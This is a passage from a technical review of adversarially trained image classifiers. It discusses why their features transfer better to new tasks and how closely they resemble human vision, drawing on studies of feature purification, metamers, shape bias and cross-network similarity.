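The standard network's accuracy on house numbers rises from 55.6% to 91.1% without any change to its filters, so those filters must already have picked up most of what the task needs, in a form that the last layer didn't pass on. If the robust network led because only it had learned the right features, adjusting the strength of existing signals shouldn't have closed the gap so easily.

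The test is imperfect because a ResNet-50 has tens of thousands of these scales and shifts, and changing them in every layer can create new combinations of old signals. The robust network also improves a lot when its normalisation adapts. But for these targets, "better organised last-layer features" describes the robust network's advantage more accurately than "features the standard network lacks".

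### Cleaning features instead of exchanging them

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue in *Feature Purification* that adversarial training cleans up a small part of each feature that standard training has already found. In their account, it mostly doesn't learn new robust features or remove existing non-robust ones.

Their model treats an image as a combination of a few elements from a large dictionary. There are d elements in total, and about k of them appear in any one image. A neuron in a standard two-layer network comes to respond strongly to one element, M_j, but gradient descent also leaves a trace of all the others:

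weights ≈ M_j + (about k/d) × (sum of the other elements)

Allen-Zhu and Li call that faint sum a dense mixture. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) builds on their account, in which standard training learns mostly robust features along with small mixtures.

Suppose the dictionary has 10,000 elements and each image contains ten of equal strength. The neuron then has a weight of 1 on its own element and 0.001 on each of the others. In an ordinary image of total size 1, the nine other elements have random signs and mostly cancel, so the mixture adds about 0.001 to the neuron's response. An attacker can spread a perturbation over all 10,000 elements with matching signs. A perturbation a tenth the size of the image then adds 0.01 through the mixture, ten times as much as the image itself does. The effect on one neuron is still small, but gradient descent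 leaves such traces in every neuron, so the effects can add up.

For data of this kind, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that standard training reaches nearly perfect clean accuracy and almost zero accuracy under attack, even with unlimited examples. Adversarial training removes the mixtures and makes the network almost perfectly robust. They also prove that no linear classifier can be robust on this data, because it can't filter out faint signals as a neuron with a threshold can. Adversarial training therefore couldn't remove mixtures in this way in the linear model of Deng and colleagues.

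To test the idea on real images, Allen-Zhu and Li trained two networks on CIFAR-10, first normally and then adversarially. They used the absolute cosine to compare neurons' weights before and after adversarial training. It is 1 for weights that point along the same line and 0 for unrelated ones. They expected at least about 0.8 for the same neuron before and after, and at most about 0.2 for different neurons, and report that the networks follow this pattern. ResNet-34's accuracy under attack rose from 0% to over 42%, while its clean accuracy was above 80% before adversarial training and above 65% after.

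That is a large gain in robustness for neurons that remain recognisable. However, the adversarial stage started from the standard weights, so some similarity was likely whatever the training did. A network trained robustly from random weights has no earlier version of each neuron to compare with. A cosine of 0.8 also allows a substantial change, since 36% of the squared length of the new weights lies outside the old direction.

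Purification alone doesn't explain the loss of accuracy on clean images, either. In the theory, the network is nearly perfect on clean images before adversarial training, so the mixtures it loses were never needed. But networks trained to be robust at a large radius lose many points of accuracy on ImageNet, so this training seems to remove useful information too. The small networks that Elimadi studied dropped faint inputs completely, which is removal rather than purification. Purification is a better explanation at very small radii, where ImageNet accuracy hardly falls.

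### Robust and non-robust features overlap

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that robust and non-robust features often come from overlapping parts of the data. This makes it harder to picture robust training as an exchange of one kind of feature for the other. For example, a non-robust feature might respond to a cat's whiskers while a robust one responds to the whole cat. Both are useful and depend on the same animal being in the picture, but a small perturbation can hide the whiskers.

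To test this, they trained classifiers on perturbed and relabelled images like those of Ilyas and colleagues, in which only non-robust features are meant to be useful. They then built test images in which only a robust network's features should be informative. To make each one, they started from a randomly chosen image and altered it to match a real image's features in the robust network. A classifier that relies on artefacts unrelated to the robust features should do no better than chance on these test images.

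The table gives accuracy (%) over test sets built with robust networks at ℓ2 radii from 1/16 to 1.

| Role of robust features in the classifier's training data | CIFAR-10 (guessing: 10%) | Nine classes from ImageNet (guessing: 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the label | 21–23 | 24–31 |
| Pointing to a wrong label | 11–14 | 22–24 |

The second row is a control with fixed wrong labels, as in Ilyas and colleagues' second experiment, so accuracy above guessing must come from non-robust features that overlap with robust ones. On the ImageNet classes, the overlap is clear. On CIFAR-10, the control's accuracy is only one to four points above guessing, so most of the result in the first row could come from traces of robust features in the training data. Springer and colleagues don't rule out that unrelated artefacts also exist.

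Overlap between features makes it less plausible that robust training simply replaces one set with another. Whiskers are part of a cat, so a standard network that has learned to detect whiskers has already learned something about the larger pattern. Removing its sensitivity to small details could then shift weight from the whiskers to the whole cat without the network learning anything new.

### Do robust networks become more alike?

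If robust training leads to general features, networks with different designs might learn similar ones. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) found in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* that robustly trained networks do so on ImageNet, once the comparison isolates what each network uses.

Two networks can look alike on ordinary photographs even if they rely on different features, because features such as dog fur and dog ears usually appear together. Jones and colleagues therefore reconstructed photographs from one network's features, again starting from unrelated pictures, so that the resulting images contained mainly what that network responds to. They then showed these images to the other networks. Jones's summary of the work, *a better index of similarity*, reports an average similarity of 0.67 among nine architectures on ordinary photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity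 was much lower on the reconstructed images, but it rose as the networks became more robust.

Klabunde and colleagues retested this with three more similarity measures and other datasets. They confirmed the rise on ImageNet. Most measures showed no reliable increase with ordinary images from CIFAR-10 or a 100-class subset of ImageNet, but similarity rose on all three datasets with reconstructed images.

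The robust networks' predictions, however, agreed with one another less often as the radius grew. Klabunde and colleagues traced this to the final layer. In networks trained at ε = 3, they replaced that layer with a new linear classifier trained for 30 passes through ImageNet. The new classifiers were less accurate than the originals but generally agreed with one another more often than the original classifiers of either robust or standard networks did. Transfer learning also replaces the final layer, so the disagreement doesn't necessarily carry over to a new task.

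*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) compares networks trained on different tasks, one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training made the input changes that the two networks ignore much more similar at every layer. But adversarial training requires both networks to ignore the same small perturbations, so part of this similarity comes directly from the training objective.

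Similarity between networks also doesn't show that their features are useful, because training that rules out most possible features will make networks more alike whether or not the remaining ones help with a new task.

### Which radius gives the most shared features?

In a second study, *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) measured how much a robust network's features overlap with those of standard networks. Using the ResNet-50s of Salman and colleagues, they altered photographs by at most 16 colour steps in 255, until the ResNet-50's features for one photograph resembled those for an unrelated one. They then checked whether another network's features for the two pictures had also become similar. The table gives the average cosine similarity for four of the twelve networks they tested.

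| Standard network | ε = 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, version 2 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| ViT (a transformer) | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| CLIP | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Two standard networks have surprisingly little in common by this measure. Slightly robust networks have the most in common with the other networks, including transformers and a model trained on captions. Springer and colleagues speculate that this is why they make good starting points for transfer.

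Transfer accuracy doesn't follow the same curve as overlap. Overlap with VGG16 rises by more than half between ε = 0 and ε = 0.1, but ResNet-50's fixed-feature accuracy hardly changes over that range on most full-size photographs. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is highest at ε = 3, where most of the extra overlap has gone. The test may also understate overlap at large ε, because it depends on alterations that a strongly robust network resists. Sharing features with many other networks explains at most a small part of why robust networks transfer better.

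### When the robustness disappears

Retraining part of a robust network on clean images can destroy its robustness. Shafahi and colleagues took a robust CIFAR-10 network with 17 blocks of layers, reset some of the last blocks and retrained them on clean images from the same dataset. With one or two blocks retrained, accuracy under attack stayed at about 46%. As they retrained more blocks, it dropped suddenly and reached zero. A robust CIFAR-100 network behaved the same way.

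They also transferred the robust CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10 by retraining all its layers, with a penalty that kept the last-layer features close to their original values. A weaker penalty let the features change more.

| Strength of the penalty | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.4 | 18.6 |
| 0.005 | 79.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.0025 | 81.9 | 15.4 |
| 0.001 | 86.2 | 4.7 |
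| 0.0000001 | 89.1 | 0.6 |

The network lost almost no robustness as it gained the first six points of clean accuracy, but it lost nearly all of it over the next ten. On this target, the original robust features limited clean accuracy, which was highest when training could change them freely.

Robust ImageNet networks can transfer better even when little of their robustness carries over to the new task. Salman and colleagues also retrained whole networks on clean images, and the robust ones still did better than standard ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They don't report how robust the networks were afterwards, but the results of Shafahi and colleagues suggest that little robustness was left. Even with frozen features, the robust ImageNet network that Nern and colleagues tested lost most of its CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack.

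The gain may never have depended on robustness, and adversarial training may have helped in some other way, for example as regularisation. Feature purification offers another possible explanation. If faint mixtures are enough to make a network vulnerable, retraining on clean images could bring them back while leaving the main part of each feature almost unchanged. Losing robustness would then be poor evidence that the network has lost the features it learned.

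Comparing a robust network's weights or features before and after transfer would help distinguish these readings, but no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this for ImageNet networks. Under either reading, the features that help on the target task are no longer robust by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, so they are better described as features shaped by robust training.

The tiny radii that work best on many full-size photographs create a similar problem. At ε = 0.01, adversarial training does almost nothing to stop a network from using even a faint detail, such as the pale wing bar in the earlier example. Any benefit at such a radius has to come from a very slight change to the features, which fits purification or regularisation much better than an exchange.

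## Are the features that transfer closer to the ones people use?

Robust networks are closer to human vision than standard ones on several tests, though still far from it. There is much less evidence that this similarity is why they transfer better.

A network can differ from human vision in two ways. It can respond to changes that people don't notice, as when adding a faint pattern to a photo of a pig makes the network classify it as an airliner. It can also fail to respond to changes that people would notice at once, so that a photograph and a patch of noise produce the same features. Adversarial training directly targets only the first difference.

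### Pictures made from robust features

Engstrom and colleagues could reconstruct recognisable images from a robust network's features but not from a standard one's, which is part of the case that robust features are human-like.

They measured the difference by limiting how far the starting picture could change. In a standard network, a small change was enough to bring the picture's features close to the target image's, but in a robust network the limit had to be much larger than the radius used in training. Adversarial training at a small radius therefore changed the network's behaviour well outside that radius.

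A second technique, feature visualisation, shows what a single feature responds to. It starts from noise or a random photograph and changes the pixels step by step to raise the feature's value, which is one of the numbers in the network's last layer. Standard networks usually produced pictures that looked meaningless or much like the starting picture, whereas robust networks produced a recognisable pattern that was the same for every starting picture. The test photographs that scored highest on the feature also contained that pattern. Engstrom and colleagues could add a feature such as stripes to an existing photograph by stopping the process early.

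Other researchers had made clearer pictures from standard networks by adding rules that favour natural-looking images. These rules make it hard to tell how much of a picture comes from the network. Engstrom and colleagues used no such rules, so their pictures are better evidence about the features the networks learned.

However, they judged the pictures by eye. Most of their examples also come from networks trained on a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and turtle, although they report similar results for the full dataset. A person may recognise stripes in a picture without using stripes to identify the animal. The pictures also don't show which features help on a new task.

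Utrera and colleagues observed that the readable patterns were still there in pictures made after transfer to CIFAR-10. That was almost guaranteed, because they had retrained only the final classifier before making the pictures.

### Which training images matter most?

Utrera and colleagues looked for a closer link between readable features and transfer by using influence functions. An influence function estimates how the loss on one test image would change if one training image counted slightly more in training:

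influence = −g(train) · H⁻¹ · g(test)

Here g is the gradient of an image's loss, which measures how quickly the loss changes with each weight, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Two images influence each other strongly if changing the weights to lower one's loss greatly changes the other's.

They retrained the last three blocks of two ResNet-50s, one standard and one adversarially trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3, on the same 3,200 CIFAR-10 images. For each test image, they then found the most influential training images.

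| Measure | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| The most influential image has the test image's label | 55.1% | 78.6% |
| At least three of the top five have that label | 53.8% | 77.3% |
| Accuracy with 3,200 training images | 83.8% | 87.6% |

For one image of a blue car, the most influential training image was a similar blue car for the robust network and a red truck for the standard one. Utrera and colleagues argue that the difference in accuracy is too small to explain such a large difference in how often the labels match. They conclude that the robust network learns from similar-looking examples, as people do, and that this at least partly explains its better transfer.

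Their appendix supports a simpler interpretation. For the usual kind of loss, the most influential image is also the nearest neighbour under a gradient-based measure of similarity, so the result means that images with the same label lie closer together in the robust network. A network could achieve this better class clustering with features that no person would recognise.

The labels also enter the calculation directly. In the final layer, an image's gradient is its features multiplied by its prediction error, which is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. Suppose a network with three classes gives every image a probability of 0.9 for the correct class and 0.05 for each of the others. The error for an image of the first class is (−0.10, 0.05, 0.05). Multiplying two images' errors entry by entry and adding the results gives 0.015 if the images share a label and −0.0075 if they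 don't. Leaving H aside, two images with the same label therefore have an advantage even before the similarity of their features is counted.

This applies to both networks, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, but it makes matching labels a poor test of whether two images look alike. A better test would show people a test image beside each network's most influential image and ask which of the two looks more like it. Utrera and colleagues illustrate the likeness with ten test images, one for each class.

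Better clustering of the target classes is also nearly the same finding as better transfer. Pretrained features that suit CIFAR-10 should place its images of trucks close together.

### Shape and texture

People recognise objects mostly by shape, while standard ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture. Researchers measure this with pictures in which the two conflict, such as a bear with the surface of a clock. Among answers that match either the shape or the texture, shape bias is the share that match the shape. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) gives values of 0.96 for people and 0.21 for a standard ResNet-50.

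Another test uses Stylized ImageNet, which consists of ImageNet photographs repainted in various artistic styles so that texture no longer indicates the class. Without retraining, the standard ResNet-50 of Utrera and colleagues scored 11.4% and the robust one scored 20.1%. After retraining on Stylized ImageNet, the scores rose to 36.1% and 64.2%. According to the paper's text, only the final layer was retrained, but according to the table's caption, three blocks were. Salman and colleagues also found that robust networks did better, both with and without retraining.

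A preference for shape alone does not seem to explain the better transfer. Salman and colleagues transferred networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, which learn to ignore texture without adversarial training. These networks did worse than the robust ones on every dataset in the study.

A strong preference for shape isn't sufficient for the transfer gains that robust networks show. If it were, the networks with the strongest preference should transfer at least as well as the others. Gavrikov and Keuper found a shape bias of 0.81 in a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, but their adversarially trained networks did best on sketches and other unusual renditions of objects at a shape bias of only about 0.5.

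Shape bias could still contribute to these gains. A network trained on repainted images never sees natural textures, which could cancel a benefit from shape. The stylised network also lacks robust networks' preference for low frequencies. When Gavrikov and Keuper filtered out everything but the low frequencies, the stylised network kept 56% of its normal accuracy on average, compared with 63% for the standard one, despite its much stronger shape bias. If a preference for low frequencies is what helps on small images, this could explain why training on stylised images doesn't bring the same gains.

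Learning to ignore texture does not make a network very robust either. Utrera and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on both ordinary and stylised images, and it scored 53.9% on ImageNet under a weak attack, compared with 52.1% for one trained on ordinary images alone. Training on stylised images alone lowered the score to 39.6%.

### Images that a network treats as the same

Engstrom and colleagues had judged their reconstructions by eye. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested similar images on people. They started from noise and changed it until a chosen layer of a network responded almost exactly as it did to a real photograph. They call the result a model metamer. Every later layer also responds in nearly the same way to the metamer and the photograph. If the network ignores only what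 people ignore, people should be able to say what the metamer shows.

Participants sorted the images into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from the early layers of standard networks, but did little better than guessing on those from the last layers, which looked mostly like noise. Self-supervised networks gave similar results.

People recognised metamers from every adversarially trained network tested more often than those from the standard network of the same design. They still couldn't recognise the late-layer metamers as reliably as natural images, even though choosing among only 16 categories makes badly distorted pictures easier to name.

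Several control experiments narrow down the cause:

- Random perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones didn't produce the same benefit.
- Training on Stylized ImageNet made no significant difference, so the problem isn't simply a preference for texture.
- Requiring the metamers of a standard network to be smooth made them easier to recognise, but not as easy as those from a robust network.

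The last result suggests that part of the problem is a standard network's sensitivity to fine patterns, which noise can reproduce.

Feather and colleagues also found that the amount of robustness mattered little. Across standard and robust networks together, robustness correlated with how recognisable the metamers were (0.73), but mostly because the two groups differed. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet, an older network, were about equally robust, and neither was adversarially trained, but people recognised one's metamers much more easily than the other's. Adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, but robustness itself doesn't seem to be the reason.

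The metamers that people could recognise were usually the ones that other networks classified correctly. Feather and colleagues conclude that adversarial training removes oddities specific to individual networks. This fits the finding that robust ImageNet networks resemble one another more closely on reconstructed images. Networks could lose these oddities without learning anything especially human.

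Recognisable metamers are necessary for a match with human vision but don't guarantee one. A program that copied its input unchanged would have recognisable metamers, because its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself.

*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) compared three stages of one robust network, a ResNet-50 trained at ε = 3, which earlier work had found approximated human metamers best. The researchers altered photographs along directions taken from the network's first, middle and last stages, and measured how large each change had to be before eight participants noticed it. Participants needed larger changes for the first stage than for the later ones. Since even a tiny change along these directions alters the network's response, this suggests that the first stage matches human vision least well.

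Fixed-feature transfer uses the last layer, so the result mildly supports the claim that transfer reuses human-like features. But the main experiment included no standard network, so it can't show that adversarial training was responsible. It also summarised each layer by how strongly its filters respond together, ignoring where in the picture they respond.

### Backgrounds

A feature can be robust without being part of the object in the picture. Grass fills much of the frame in many photographs of cows, and a perturbation at ε = 3 is far too small to make it look like sand. Grass can therefore be a robust feature for "cow" under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. Adversarial training does not penalize a network for using the grass, and may increase its weight by making small details of the animal less reliable.

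*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) reports that adversarially trained classifiers rely on backgrounds more than standard classifiers do. People notice backgrounds too, but they can still recognise an object against an unusual one, such as a cow on a beach.

Background features could help with transfer, especially to scenes. The transfer results provide little evidence of this, since the ResNet-50 trained at ε = 3 does worse than the standard one on SUN397, a scene dataset.

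### Where robust networks and people disagree

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested where robust networks draw the line between classes. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four networks, all trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, confidently disagreed. For example, one network might classify a picture as a lion and the other as a race car. For each picture, ten people chose between the two networks' answers.

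Each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The other participants' majority choice predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the networks did no better than chance.

Those scores have to average about 50% across the four networks, because the two networks behind each picture always disagree, so every human answer counts for one and against the other. The meaningful result is that none of the four stood out. In a simulation where people's answers followed one network's predictions, that network scored more than 85% on the same kind of picture.

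A fairer estimate comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher clean accuracy or greater robustness did not agree with people more often. Pairs of these networks agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so they did not share a non-human way of classifying the pictures.

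Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training controls a network's answers only near its training images. These pictures lie farther away, where the training objective doesn't directly specify the boundaries between classes. Images from a new task may often lie there too.

The study didn't include standard networks, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training brought the networks closer to people. Reznik and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment on digits and CIFAR-10 that did make this comparison. When a standard network and a robust one disagreed about a picture, people tended to agree with the robust one. So robust networks can be more human-like than standard ones and still disagree with people far more than people disagree with each other.

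A wider survey found only a loose connection between robustness and human likeness. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) compared 118 networks on 106 tests from Brain-Score, a collection that includes tests of similarity to brain recordings and to human behaviour. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack. Similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest attack size and was not significantly related to accuracy at the two larger sizes.

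Results varied widely between tests. Networks that preferred shape to texture tended to be more robust, but on many of the behavioural tests, the more human-like networks were less robust at the larger attack sizes. Even the largest attacks were very small, at most one colour step in 255, and Hoak and colleagues didn't compare networks of equal clean accuracy. Still, similarity to human vision isn't a single property that rises with robustness.

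### Does human likeness predict transfer?

To answer this, researchers would have to take networks that are equally accurate on ImageNet but differ in how closely they match people, and compare how well they transfer to new tasks. None of the studies discussed here does exactly that.

Gavrikov and Keuper come fairly close to testing this. They compared 48 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, some of them adversarially, and measured three traits on which networks differ from people: their preference for shape or texture, their use of low or high spatial frequencies, and the band of frequencies they need to recognise an object. They also tested the networks on ordinary ImageNet images, damaged images, unusual renditions such as sketches, and images altered by adversarial attacks.

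None of the traits predicted performance across all four kinds of test, and more human-like networks sometimes did worse. Networks with a stronger shape bias were less accurate on ordinary images. Networks that could make some use of high frequencies, even in pictures that look like noise to people, did better on everything except attacked images. Among the adversarially trained networks, performance on sketches and other renditions rose and then fell as shape bias increased.

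Their study kept the architecture fixed but let accuracy vary. It used the ImageNet classes throughout and didn't retrain the networks, so it tested whether features hold up under new conditions rather than on new tasks. Feather and colleagues found a similar result with metamers. Across 26 networks, how well people recognised a network's metamers did not correlate significantly with how well the network handled damaged or unusual images such as silhouettes.

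Other researchers have tested cause more directly by changing how closely a network matches people and measuring the effect on new tasks, with mixed results. They usually adjust the network's features to match human judgements of which pictures are most alike.

- *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) summarises two such methods. One kept accuracy on later tasks the same or raised it slightly, as long as it preserved the finer relations between images, while cruder adjustments lowered it. The other improved counting, image retrieval and segmentation.
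- *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) reports benefits when there are few training examples, and for detecting unfamiliar kinds of image.
- *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes earlier findings that such adjustments help retrieval but may hurt classification, and that matching people's broad groupings has different effects from matching their fine distinctions.

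Matching human judgements can therefore help with some new tasks, but the reported effect is least favourable for classification, the main task in the transfer experiments. These studies also don't show whether adversarial training helps in the same way.

The difference between broad and fine groupings could matter for robust networks. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) found that a network trained to sort images into only 64 broad classes matched human similarity judgements in a way that a network trained on 1,000 classes did not, even after the researchers reduced its features to their main components. Training on broad classes does little to teach a network the details that separate two species of sparrow. A network could therefore match people's general sense of which things are alike and still be a poor starting point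 for identifying bird species.

Comparing the three kinds of training also suggests that human likeness and transfer can come apart.

| Training | Can people recognise its metamers? | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | More often than those of a standard network | Better on small images, often worse on sharp photographs at large radii |
| Random noise | No comparable gain | Better than standard on six small-image datasets |
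| Stylised images | No gain | Worse than adversarial training |

The noise result is the most informative because training with noise improved transfer without making metamers much more recognisable. The evidence is indirect, since the metamer and transfer results come from different networks. Noise also improved transfer less than adversarial training did.

The transfer results are also hard to explain by a general likeness to human vision. The ResNet-50 trained at ε = 3 does much better than a standard one on CIFAR-10 but much worse on Birdsnap. People can recognise a truck in a tiny blurred picture and also tell apart two birds that differ by a wing bar, so a network whose features were closer to the ones people use should have done better on both datasets.
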